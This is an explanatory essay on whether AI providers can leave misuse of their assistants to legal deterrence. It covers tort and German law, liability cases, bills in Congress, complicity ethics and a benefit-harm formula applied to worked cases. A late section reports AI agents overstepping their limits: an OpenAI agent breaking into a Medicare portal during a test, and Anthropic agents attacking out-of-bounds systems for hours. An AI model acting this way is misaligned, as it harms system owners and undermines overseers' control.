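A provider can identify a user before it answers, instead of trying to trace an anonymous one after a crime. In November 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

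An approved organisation is easier to trace than a stranger with an email address. It has an office, managers and a legal identity, and usually keeps records of which employee used which system. It probably has assets or insurance too, so verified access, unlike better logs alone, can help when an offender can't pay damages as well as when one disappears. Requiring an application also screens who gets an answer. If ten in 10,000 members of the public would misuse a piece of security advice, the proportion among the staff of established security companies is likely to be lower, even without deterrence.

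Knowing which organisation has access doesn't identify the person who misused it, though. An employee can misuse the company's access, or a thief can steal an employee's password, so that the records identify the wrong person. An approved company might also be a front. The provider therefore has to keep checking how people use the model after approving them, and the approved company has to be able to work out who typed what.

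Verification also shuts out people who have good reasons but don't belong to an organisation, such as independent security researchers. Providers could check individuals' passports instead, but people who have no documents or don't trust the company would lose access. Verified access makes the most sense for a small number of professionals who need dangerous detail that a provider would otherwise refuse to everyone. Misusers who can get similar help from a downloaded model will not apply for verified access.

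### The privacy objection

Using logs to deter ten misusers among 10,000 users means keeping records of what all 10,000 asked. Many people tell assistants about illnesses, debts or violent partners, and may have good reason to fear a record of it. A hacker could steal the logs, or a husband's lawyer might demand them in a divorce. A government that punishes dissent could get them with the same kind of warrant used to investigate burglary. An act that is legal when someone asks about it may also become a crime a few years later, while the record still exists.

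One reply is that storing a conversation is less intrusive than reading it. A provider could lock its logs and open them only under a court order, as a bank might with a customer's records. That would protect most people from curious employees and preserve evidence. But the provider couldn't use sealed logs to spot a planned burglary and prevent it.

Providers could instead keep only conversations on dangerous subjects for long periods. Software would still have to scan every conversation to find them, though many people would mind a program that discards their messages less than an archive that keeps them. The loss of privacy would then fall on people who ask about these subjects for good reasons, including victims. A woman who asks how stalkers track phones has more to lose from a long-lived record than most users do.

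O'Leary's letter acknowledges this tension, and describes OpenAI as trying to detect serious violence while protecting the privacy of the vast majority who use its products responsibly. The balance between these aims should depend on the request. Explaining how a common lock works helps burglars so little that a provider can justify it without extra logging. For instructions that could kill thousands of people, withholding the detail from everyone protects privacy better than answering and then monitoring everyone who asked. The case for surveillance is strongest for harms between these extremes that only a pattern across many messages reveals, such as fraud.

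### Whether users know

Logs can deter a person only if he knows that the provider keeps his conversations and that the police can get them, though they can help convict him even if he doesn't. People who type incriminating questions into an assistant under their own names presumably haven't thought about this, or don't expect anyone to look. A user who has been banned knows that someone looked, but the Tumbler Ridge killer used ChatGPT again after a ban.

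Providers could make the risk of being traced and prosecuted better known, for example with a notice beside the text box. But honest users would see the notice too, and a warning that deters a fraudster from asking for a fake invoice might also deter a frightened woman from asking about her husband.

Publicity would also lead careful misusers to avoid the logs. Suppose four of ten misusers know that the police can obtain their chats. Two give up and two switch to a downloaded model, while the other six ask openly and leave evidence. The logs then deter two people and may help convict six. If a campaign told all ten about the risk, and they divided in the same way, five would give up and five would switch. The campaign would deter three more people, but the police would have no conversations to find.

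## When law and ethics let a helper assume that others will obey the law

Police charge so few burglars and fraudsters that an assistant can't count on them to catch someone who misuses its help. Courts nevertheless let people assume, most of the time, that others will not commit crimes. Courts use this assumption to decide who is to blame for a crime, so it can apply even where the police catch few criminals. For example, a hardware shop that sells a crowbar isn't careless merely because most burglaries go unsolved.

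### The ordinary assumption

In August 1987 two muggers pushed Harold Hutchins into an unlit entrance for armoured cars in Seattle and robbed him. He sued the building's owner and managers, arguing that the dark entrance had given the muggers somewhere to hide. In *Hutchins v. 1001 Fourth Ave. Assocs.* (1991), the Supreme Court of Washington held that the owner and managers had no general duty to protect passers-by from criminals.

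The judges drew on the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law. Under section 302B, an act can be negligent if it creates an unreasonable risk that someone else will deliberately cause harm, "even though such conduct is criminal". But according to the official comments, people have much less reason to expect deliberate wrongdoing than carelessness, and may normally assume that others will obey the law.

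The court had practical reasons for keeping this assumption even in a high-crime city. Without it, everyone would have to take extraordinary care to avoid liability for other people's crimes. The judges also thought that protecting the public was the government's job. They cited a New York court that had doubted whether making owners liable would reduce street crime much, since muggers have so many other places to hide in a city. This is similar to the argument that a lock-picking answer gives burglars little extra help.

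Most people have a similar intuition. According to *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, law students usually begin by blaming the criminal and doubting that anyone else should be liable for carelessness.

The law is stricter with people who act than with people who fail to act. Recreation Law's *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302* (2020) reproduces the general rule that anyone who takes a positive step must use reasonable care to protect others from the risks it creates. People who merely fail to help usually have a duty only if they have a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, as a school has with its pupils. An assistant that explains how to open a lock takes a positive step, so a court could judge the explanation more strictly than the provider's failure to call the police after reading the conversation.

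### How foreseeability removes the excuse

The assumption no longer holds when a crime is so likely that a careful person would have guarded against it. In one of the Restatement's examples, someone leaves a large reel of cable at the top of a hill on Halloween, in a neighbourhood where young people regularly do damage that night. If boys roll it down the hill and injure somebody, the person who left it there may be liable, though he probably would not be on any other night.

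Another exception covers acts likely to defeat a protection the victim has set up, such as a lock. Telling a user how to get past the lock on his neighbour's back door comes much closer to this exception than explaining how pin locks work in general, which doesn't open any particular door.

A careless helper may still argue that the criminal caused the harm. Under section 448 he usually wins, because a deliberate crime counts as a superseding cause, which breaks the legal link between his carelessness and the harm. This holds even if he created the opportunity for the crime, unless he should have realised that someone was likely to take it. Under section 449, the crime is also no defence when the risk of it is what made the conduct careless, as when a security guard leaves a door open and a burglar gets in.

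The Michigan Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a Detroit landlord in *Johnston v. Harris* (1972). A youth hiding in the building's dim, unlocked vestibule had attacked and robbed an elderly tenant. The lower courts thought the landlord's failings had not legally caused the attack. The Supreme Court disagreed, because it was foreseeable that such a vestibule would attract muggers in an area with so much crime. It compared the case to one in which a bartender threw out a customer, knowing that two men who had been bothering the customer were waiting outside.

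Hutchins and the Detroit tenant were both mugged in dark entrances, but a landlord has a relationship with a tenant, while Hutchins was a stranger to the building. Hutchins also relied on section 449, but the Washington court replied that this section deals only with causation and doesn't show that the owner was negligent. Similarly, a burglar's free choice wouldn't automatically excuse an AI provider, but the victim would first have to show that answering the burglar was careless.

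The Restatement has no fixed rule for deciding that. Another comment on section 302B lists factors to weigh, including the wrongdoer's known character, the temptation or opportunity, the gravity of the harm, the burden of precautions and the possibility that somebody else will take responsibility for preventing the harm. A helper can therefore give some weight to the chance that the police will prevent it, but only as one factor among several.

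A provider can foresee misuse in general without foreseeing it in any particular conversation. In the earlier example, each person who asks about a lock has only a 0.1% chance of being a burglar, but somebody will almost certainly misuse the answer. Muggings in downtown Seattle were foreseeable in the same general way, and the court still required more. If general foreseeability were enough, every maker of crowbars would be liable for burglaries. For an answer that could help kill thousands of people, though, a 0.1% chance is far too high.

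Economists also favor limiting liability because broad liability can discourage useful activities. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) gives the example of a stadium whose fence is nine feet high but should be ten. The owner should pay only for balls that fly over at between nine and ten feet, because a proper fence would not have stopped the higher ones. Similarly, suppose 100 burglars read an answer that raises their chance of success from 30% to 31%. Of the 31 successful burglaries, 30 would have happened anyway. If each costs $1,500, the answer added $1,500 of harm, but a provider liable for every burglary that followed a conversation would owe $46,500. Ben-Shahar notes that liability this broad can be "crushing", and a provider facing it would refuse to help the locked-out tenant. If liability is too narrow, however, the provider has too little reason to be careful.

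### The German principle of trust

German courts reach a similar position through the *Vertrauensgrundsatz*, or principle of trust, which they developed for road traffic. A driver who follows the rules may rely on others to follow them too, and needn't brake at every side road in case someone ignores a stop sign. This no longer applies when he has a concrete reason to expect a mistake, for example because a small child is playing at the kerb.

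Legal scholars have extended the principle to deliberate crimes. Claus Roxin, one of the most influential, argued that a helper may trust other people unless they show a recognisable inclination to commit an offence. Germany's Federal Court of Justice used a similar idea in a 2000 case about bank staff who helped customers evade tax by moving money abroad anonymously. A helper who knows that the customer's only aim is a crime is guilty of assisting it, even if the help is ordinary business. If he only thinks a crime is possible, he usually commits no offence, unless he recognises a risk so high that by helping he has in effect sided with someone bent on crime.

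A question about a common lock shows no inclination to commit a crime, but a remark about robbing the neighbours while they are on holiday does. The German test depends mainly on signs about the particular person, whereas the American test also considers how bad the harm would be. This makes the German test a poor guide to rare, catastrophic misuse. If one of 10,000 people who ask politely about a pathogen is planning mass murder, he may show no sign of it, and a helper who looked only for signs would answer him.

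### A murder manual and a social network

In 1993 Lawrence Horn hired James Perry to kill his ex-wife Mildred and their eight-year-old son Trevor, so that Horn would get the $2 million settlement Trevor had received for injuries that left him paralysed. Perry killed both of them and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. He had followed a manual for contract killers published by Paladin Enterprises, and the victims' families sued the company.

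Paladin wanted a ruling on free speech alone, so for that purpose it conceded that it had intended the book to help criminals and that the book had helped Perry. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not bar the families' claim, and it sent the case back for trial. The Supreme Court refused to hear Paladin's appeal, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reported, and Paladin later settled.

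The ruling depends heavily on Paladin's concession that it meant to help murderers, which an AI provider is unlikely to make. The judges accepted that the First Amendment may sometimes forbid liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse information, particularly when a publisher addresses a large and mixed audience.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned companies that did not intend to help terrorists. In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an American anti-terrorism law, alleging that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms, recommended its posts to people likely to be interested and did too little to remove them.

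The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". It adapted a framework from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a court held a woman liable for a killing by the burglar she lived with because she had knowingly helped run his business. Under this framework, courts consider the nature of the wrong, how much help the defendant gave and for how long, whether the defendant was present, and the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer and state of mind. The less help a victim can show, the more knowledge they have to show, and vice versa.

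The social media companies had helped ISIS very little. They treated it much like any other user, and the family did not allege that the gunman had planned the attack on their platforms. The Court also worried that the family's theory would make the companies liable for every ISIS attack in the world.

An assistant that answers one person's question falls between Paladin and Twitter. It writes the instructions itself in response to the question, whereas the social networks carried other people's posts with almost no screening. A court would find it harder to call this "passive nonfeasance", the Supreme Court's phrase for the companies' failure to act. But the provider offers the same service to everyone and does not want a burglary to succeed, so explaining a lock to a stranger would probably not count as aiding and abetting. The provider's legal position is much weaker if the user has described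 the burglary first. Even then, a court would have to decide whether the company "knows" about a message that only its model has processed.

### Later Supreme Court rulings

The Supreme Court has since decided three more cases about companies accused of helping wrongdoers, and the companies won all of them.

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they had helped dealers sell guns illegally. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit on 5 June 2025. Justice Kagan wrote in the opinion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), that a manufacturer isn't an accomplice to every independent retailer it fails to keep within the law. Howe (2025) reports in *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* that Mexico had complained about industry-wide practices without identifying the dealers who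 broke the law. A complaint that an assistant is generally too useful to criminals would have the same weakness. But a burglary victim who can produce the burglar's conversation with the assistant can identify a specific crime and criminal.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, an internet provider that Sony had sued over music piracy by Cox's subscribers. Cox had received more than 160,000 infringement notices, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that a provider is now liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement, meaning it encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the outcome but would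 have kept other grounds for liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

Under the majority's approach, a company isn't liable merely for continuing to serve known wrongdoers, even after many warnings. That is encouraging for AI providers, but the case concerned copyright, where money can make up for most of the harm. A court might be more willing to find a company liable when someone has died.

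In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 23 June 2026, the plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance technology for China, which used it to find them and persecute them for their religion. The Court held that judges may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute, an eighteenth-century law on foreigners' suits over breaches of international law, and that a separate law against torture does not cover aiding and abetting. The votes were 6–3 and 8–1, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*. The Court decided only that neither law let the plaintiffs sue Cisco for helping, not whether Cisco was to blame.

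All four rulings concern federal law. They make it harder to sue a provider as an accomplice, but states have their own negligence rules and could still hold a provider liable for a careless answer.

### Suits against chatbot providers

The families of the Tumbler Ridge victims accuse OpenAI of both negligence and aiding and abetting. On 7 December 2026 OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the suits, including British Columbia's, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). A few days earlier a judge had refused to keep the killer's conversations entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions.

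OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn the police, because it does not have the relationship with users that a psychotherapist has with a patient. American law does treat therapists differently. In one case cited in *Hutchins*, a psychiatrist had to take reasonable precautions to protect people whom a dangerous patient might harm, and could have asked a court to keep the patient in hospital. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't know them as well as a therapist knows a patient. But OpenAI's staff had reviewed and banned this account, so they knew more about the killer than about an ordinary user.

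OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused the killer's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. This is good evidence against the claim that it aided her. It may help OpenAI less on negligence, since the company could have learned from 1,800 refusals that she was dangerous, depending on what she had asked for.

In another suit, a victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also invoked the First Amendment, which the widow argues cannot protect its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In a North Carolina case, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions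 about her husband and wrote her a "personalized plan" for murdering him (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). If they can prove that, the help was far more specific than anything Twitter gave ISIS, and more personal than Paladin's book.

As of early December 2026, these suits had produced arguments from both sides and the ruling on secrecy, but no reported decision on whether a provider is liable for a user's violence against others. A court has gone further in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about the suicide of a 14-year-old user. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. That may matter to the First Amendment defence in the Florida shooting case, but it doesn't settle when a provider is liable for someone else's crime.

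### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace these uncertain rules with a statute. As of 4 December 2026, it had three major proposals on advanced AI before it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The other two, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

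The SAFE AI Act's phrase seems to describe an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers on its own better than it describes an answer that a burglar uses a week later. The Act's effect on ordinary questions would depend on whether the final text treats an answer as an action against the eventual victim. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is more relevant because it would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs or missing warnings.

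### The moral case for leaving misuse to the law

A provider might escape liability and still have done something wrong. The moral argument for answering, and leaving misuse to the law, runs roughly as follows:

1. Adults are responsible for what they freely choose to do.
2. Society has police and courts to judge those choices, and a helper has neither their evidence nor their authority.
3. Refusing everyone who might misuse an answer burdens people who have done nothing wrong.

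So a helper may answer and leave any crime to the criminal and the courts.

The person who commits a crime is fully responsible for it, but that doesn't clear the helper. A bank robber is fully responsible for a robbery, and so is the friend who drives him away. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally take part in it, even if their own contribution makes no difference. He discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which any one airman's absence would have changed almost nothing. On this view, someone who joins a burglar's plan can't excuse himself by saying that the burglar could have found the same instructions in a library. But an assistant that explains to a stranger how a lock works has not joined any plan.

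Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin set a lower bar for complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They think a person can be complicit by knowingly contributing to a wrong without sharing its purpose. A locksmith who sells picks to a man who has just said he is planning a burglary is complicit, even if the locksmith hates burglary and only wants the money. How much blame he deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible he is for his own act, how much he contributed and how far he shared the criminal's aim. The size of the contribution therefore matters to them in a way it doesn't to Kutz.

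Neither account easily covers a provider that knows ten of its 10,000 users will use an answer to commit burglary but doesn't know which ten. If that knowledge made the provider complicit in those burglaries, anyone who sells kitchen knives would be complicit in stabbings. It seems more accurate to say that the provider exposes other people to a risk. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the answer adds to the danger and how bad the harm would be, not on what the burglar deserves.

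The second premise is a good reason for an assistant not to accuse people, but refusing isn't a punishment. A shopkeeper who won't sell petrol to a man threatening to burn down his brother's house isn't convicting him of anything. The premise also depends on the courts getting a chance to judge. Few frauds lead to a charge, so if a fraudster is left to the courts, usually nothing happens to him. And some courts don't deserve this trust. A dissident who asks how to avoid surveillance may be breaking the law of a government that jails its critics.

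The third premise is strongest when a request is common and the harm is small, because nearly everyone a refusal affects is innocent. But the burglar's neighbour is also innocent and doesn't benefit from the answer.

In their work on compromise, Lepora and Goodin examine the aid agencies that fed Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide, in camps where the food also sustained people who had carried out the killings. Some agencies left and others stayed. Contributing to a wrong counts against staying, but a great enough good can outweigh it. The refugees had few other sources of food, whereas a novelist can still write a poisoning scene without the working details of the poison.

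Deterrence is not part of any of the three premises. They would apply in much the same way if the threat of prison had never stopped anybody. In that case, fewer crimes would make the same answer easier to justify only if something other than the threat of prison prevented them.

### Punishment for the helper

A human helper such as a locksmith risks prosecution and the loss of his licence and reputation if he knowingly teaches a burglar to open a particular door, so he has a reason to look closely at a suspicious customer. Nobody can fine or imprison an AI assistant, so an assistant that relies on the law to restrain users is relying on a threat that it doesn't face itself.

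For ordinary harms, the threat of liability works reasonably well when it applies to the assistant's provider, which decides how to train the model. The provider doesn't need to be present in each conversation, because it can change how the model answers everyone who asks the same thing. It can also usually pay damages, which many burglars can't. If it expects to pay for careless answers, it has a financial reason to act as a gatekeeper.

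But the legal threat to the provider is still uncertain. The Supreme Court has narrowed liability for helpers, and the negligence suits are undecided. Victims also can't sue the provider unless they find out that the criminal used an assistant, so a provider could lose every lawsuit and still pay for only part of the harm its careless answers caused.

Very large harms are also a problem because the provider may be unable to pay the damages. If each life is valued at $10 million, an attack that kills 100 people costs $1 billion, which a large AI company could pay but a small one couldn't. An attack that kills 100,000 costs $1 trillion, which almost no provider could pay.

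Liability can also make a provider too cautious. If an answer about locks saves each of 9,990 honest people $20 and causes one extra burglary costing $1,500, it does $199,800 of good and $1,500 of harm. The provider may have to pay the $1,500, but it collects only a small part of the $199,800 through subscriptions. If the answer earns it less than $1,500, a provider that considers only its own finances will refuse.

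## Weighing benefit, harm and deterrence in worked cases

A provider that counted everyone's gains and losses, instead of only its own, could estimate whether an answer does more good than harm. Since everyone who sends the same message gets much the same answer, it would have to add up the effects on all of them. The estimate needs six quantities:

- m is the share of people sending the message who would misuse the answer if they had no fear of punishment.
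- b is the benefit to each of the other users.
- u is the uplift, the rise in a misuser's chance of causing the harm.
- H is the size of the harm.
- R is the part of the harm that someone later undoes or compensates.
- d is the share of misusers whom the threat of punishment deters.

Each request brings an average benefit of (1 − m)b and an average harm of m·u·(1 − d)(H − R). The assistant should help when

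(1 − m)b > m·u·(1 − d)(H − R)

Solving for d gives the lowest level of deterrence that justifies helping:

d = 1 − (1 − m)b / [m·u·(H − R)]

If the result is negative, helping is worthwhile even if the law deters nobody.

The formula ignores the misuser's gains. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) count offenders' gains as part of social welfare in *Public Enforcement of Law*, though they note that leaving out these gains would mainly make more acts look undesirable.

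### Three invented cases

Suppose an answer is worth $5 to each honest user. The table applies the formula to a theft, a lasting injury and an attack that kills 100 people, with each death valued at $10 million. All the numbers are invented.

| Harm | m | u | H | R | Expected harm per request without deterrence | Lowest d that justifies helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1% | 2% | $10,000 | $2,000 | $1.60 | None needed |
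| Lasting injury | 1% | 2% | $100,000 | $0 | $20 | About 75% |
| Attack that kills 100 people | 0.01% | 1% | $1 billion | $0 | $1,000 | About 99.5% |

Suppose 10,000 people ask the question that could help a thief, 100 of them intend to misuse the answer, and the answer leads to two extra thefts. Each theft costs $8,000 after compensation, so the total harm is $16,000, or $1.60 per request. The 9,900 honest users gain $5 each, which is $49,500 in total, or $4.95 per request. The benefit exceeds the harm, so the assistant should help whether or not the police ever catch anyone.

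With the same number of misusers, the answer that could help someone cause an injury leads to two extra injuries, which cost $200,000. That is about four times what the honest users gain, so the law would have to stop about three-quarters of the misusers to make helping worthwhile. This is the only one of the three cases where a realistic disagreement about deterrence could change the decision.

In the attack case, one in 10,000 requests comes from a misuser, and the answer raises his chance of success by only one percentage point. The expected harm is still $10 million, against a benefit of just under $50,000. Deterrence would have to stop 99.5% of such people for the benefit to match the harm, and would-be mass murderers are among the people punishment deters least.

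So the assumption that the law will deter misusers matters only in a middle band, where the harm would outweigh the benefit without deterrence but not with it. The band widens as d rises. If the law deters half of all misusers, the expected harm that a provider can accept doubles, from $4.95 to $9.90 per request. If it deters nine in ten, the limit is $49.50. Nobody has measured d for people who misuse assistants. Guessing that it is one half only doubles the limit, and estimates of uplift can easily be wrong by more than a factor of two.

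### Counting deterrence twice

Developers usually estimate m from how often people misuse something in practice, and that rate already reflects any deterrent effect of existing laws.

Suppose 40 of 10,000 people who ask about a lock would use the answer in a burglary if they didn't fear arrest, and that fear stops 30 of them. A researcher who counts burglaries will find ten misusers, a rate of 0.1%. If the developer then multiplies that rate by a quarter because the law deters 75% of misusers, he counts the same deterrence twice and estimates 2.5 misusers in 10,000 instead of ten.

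The mistake can reverse a decision. In the injury case, suppose the 1% came from a count of people who had used such answers to hurt someone. The expected harm is then $20 per request, and the assistant should refuse. A developer who wrongly assumed that the law would deter another 80% would estimate the expected harm at $4, and the assistant would help.

To avoid this, the developer can either use the rate that would exist without punishment along with an estimate of d, or use the observed rate and set d to zero. The observed rate is usually easier to get. A count of people who mention a plan falls between the two rates, because some of them may still be deterred. The same problem can affect R. If victims report their losses net of insurance payments, the developer shouldn't subtract those payments again.

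A misuse rate observed in one place may also not hold in another. If the law deterred 30 of 40 would-be burglars in a town with good police, the misuse rate could be four times as high in a town with no police.

### Applying the method to other requests

A user asks for a convincing email that appears to come from a company's IT department. Security trainers send emails like this to test their colleagues, but fraudsters use them to steal passwords (phishing). A single template can reach thousands of people, so H is much larger than one victim's loss, although banks may recover some of the money. Uplift is small for a fraudster who can copy an old template and larger for one who writes the victims' language badly. Very few frauds lead to a charge, so d should be close to zero unless the developer has good evidence otherwise. If the template seems worth providing only when the law deters most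 fraudsters, the assistant shouldn't provide it.

A request for a private person's home address is different because stalking victims often know who their stalker is. That should make deterrence stronger, but police charge few of the stalkers they could name, and some stalkers act out of rage or obsession. The uplift can be high, because finding the address may be the hardest step for a man whose former partner has moved to get away from him. The violence that might follow is irreversible. An old friend who has lost touch would also benefit from the address, but could ask a relative to pass on a letter instead. This makes b smaller than it first appears, so the assistant should generally decline to find the address.

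Legal deterrence does not prevent harm from lawful acts. Suppose a betting company operates in a country that lets it send bonuses to customers who are trying to give up gambling, and it asks an assistant to write the messages. No court will punish the company or make it repay anyone, so d and R are both zero. Nearly every company that sends this request will use the answer in the same way, so there is hardly anyone with a different purpose who would benefit from it. The assistant therefore has to weigh the harm to gamblers directly against whatever the company and its other customers gain.

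An assistant shouldn't treat every lawful harm as misuse. A new café may put the one across the road out of business, and the law allows this partly because customers gain from the competition. If a developer counted the old café's losses as harm (H) and ignored those gains, the assistant would refuse to help people write business plans.

Suppose instead that a security ministry asks for software to identify people in photographs of a protest, in a country where no court has ever ruled against the ministry. Everyone would know who was responsible for the arrests that followed, but the police who could investigate work for the same government, so d is about zero despite perfect traceability. The people arrested are also unlikely to get compensation. OpenAI lists persecution and mass surveillance among the harms its models should never facilitate, so under its 2025 rules they should refuse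 a request like this without estimating its benefits.

The same ministry might want help translating a passport form, which carries little risk and is useful to travellers. Where independent courts can stop a government agency and end officials' careers, the law may restrain the agency better than it restrains most burglars. A provider can check how a country's courts behave before signing a contract with its government.

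Deterrence can also prevent something good. A woman in a dictatorship asks how to pass a banned newspaper to her friends without the police finding out who reads it. If the developer counts everyone who breaks the law as a misuser, she is part of m, and stopping her through fear of prison counts as a success. But if the newspaper harms nobody, she belongs with the honest users, and the answer may be worth far more than $5 to her.

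A gang might ask the same question about keeping its own messages private. A good answer would lower its chance of capture and so weaken deterrence for all its crimes. But general advice about private communication is easy to find, so the answer would give the gang little extra help, while the dissidents, journalists and frightened spouses who need it would gain a lot. Instructions for defeating one particular police system would need more caution. A developer also has to decide which laws are unjust, and a technology company has no special qualifications for that. Asking who the act would hurt is easier than judging the law, though it won't settle every case. For example, a dissident who wants to derail a government train may kill the driver, even if the cause is just.

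### When the assistant causes the harm itself

In all these cases, a person might misuse an answer. An assistant that acts on its own can also do harm that nobody wanted.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that the agent was looking for figures on Australia's spending on medicines as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, the agent found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public data and created a small test file on the server.

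OpenAI told the Australian authorities it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the unauthorised access and for how the company had responded. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

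If nobody at OpenAI meant the agent to break in, then m is zero, and the formula wrongly puts the expected harm at zero too. The expected harm should also include the chance that the agent does harm during an innocent task, multiplied by the cost of that harm. Suppose one task in 100,000 ends in a break-in that costs $1 million to clean up. The expected cost is then $10 per task, so if each task is worth $5, the agent does more harm than good even though every user is honest.

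The factor (1 − d) doesn't apply to this extra term, because the agent faces no legal punishment. It is also hard to hold anyone else legally responsible. The lawyer Blaine Hattie explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that an AI agent has no legal personality and so can't have intent or knowledge in law. A prosecutor would have to prove fault in the person or company that deployed it, which Hattie expects to be very difficult when the agent did something its operator hadn't directed or foreseen. In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, Cory Alpert argues that a hostile act may now have no human decision behind it. Alpert also mentions that in August 2026 Anthropic caught its own agents attacking other organisations' systems, and that the attacks went on for hours after the agents' logs showed that the target was out of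 bounds.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec distinguishes harmful instructions from cases where the assistant pursues the wrong goal or makes a mistake in carrying out the right one. Legal deterrence aimed at users can reduce only the harm that comes from harmful instructions. For the other two, the Spec relies on measures such as asking clarifying questions and limiting side effects. It also tells the assistant to take extra care because some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are hard or impossible to reverse.

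The law can still deter the company. After the breach, a government review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for AI developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. This is close to what economists call fault-based liability, under which a company can avoid punishment by taking adequate care. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, a $700 precaution would prevent $1,000 of harm, and the chance of detection is 25%. Any fine above $2,800 makes the precaution cheaper than risking the fine.

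But the chance of detection may depend heavily on the company itself. OpenAI found the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, in a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, and the agency's own investigation began with that email. If Australia fined companies for breaches but not for hiding them, a company in OpenAI's position might do better to say nothing. The government's plan addresses this by also penalising companies that don't report incidents quickly.

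### What a partial answer changes

So far the calculations have compared a full answer with a refusal, but safe completion is often better than either.

Suppose a partial answer is worth $4 to an honest user, compared with $5 for the full answer, and gives a misuser a tenth of the uplift. In the injury case, the partial answer's benefit is $3.96 per request and its expected harm is $2, even without deterrence. The assistant should therefore give at least the partial answer. It should refuse the full one if there is no deterrence.

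The partial answer also makes the full one harder to justify, because honest users lose less without the full one. The missing detail would add $0.99 of benefit and $18 of harm per request, so the law would have to deter 94.5% of misusers to make it worth including, up from about 75% when the only alternative was refusal. Even in the theft case, where the full answer needed no deterrence, the partial answer is now slightly better unless the law deters at least 31% of misusers. Relying on the law therefore requires stronger evidence when a good partial answer is available.

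Cutting the uplift tenfold isn't enough for the attack, because the expected harm only falls from $1,000 to $100 per request, which is still far more than $4. The partial answer would have to remove more than 99.6% of the uplift, so it could contain little beyond general facts that barely help an attacker.

These results depend on how much of the benefit a partial answer still provides. For the locked-out tenant, that might be almost none. Since explaining a common lock does little harm, he should probably get full instructions.

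### Rights, fairness and uncertain inputs

Giving an answer can be wrong even when the formula's total favors it. Suppose 1,000 fans would each enjoy knowing where an actress lives, and none of them would misuse her address. Under the formula, the assistant should give it to all of them. But she has a reasonable claim to decide who knows where she lives, and the loss of her privacy doesn't become acceptable because enough fans are curious. The formula could count that loss as a harm of every answer, though someone would still have to assign it a numerical value, and many people would say that rights shouldn't be valued that way.

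Users may also have a claim to information. OpenAI commits to giving ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix has a strong claim to a warning, even if a few other people might misuse it.

The formula also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. If deterrence stops 80% of misusers in the injury case, helping 10,000 people creates $49,500 of benefit and $40,000 of expected harm. By the formula, the assistant should help, but each honest user gains $5 while an injured person loses $100,000 without compensation. A provider could compensate victims out of its revenue, but only if it learned that its answer had been involved. Measuring benefits in dollars is also unfair when b is what people would pay for an answer, because a poor tenant may need to get into his home as badly as a rich one but can't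 offer as much.

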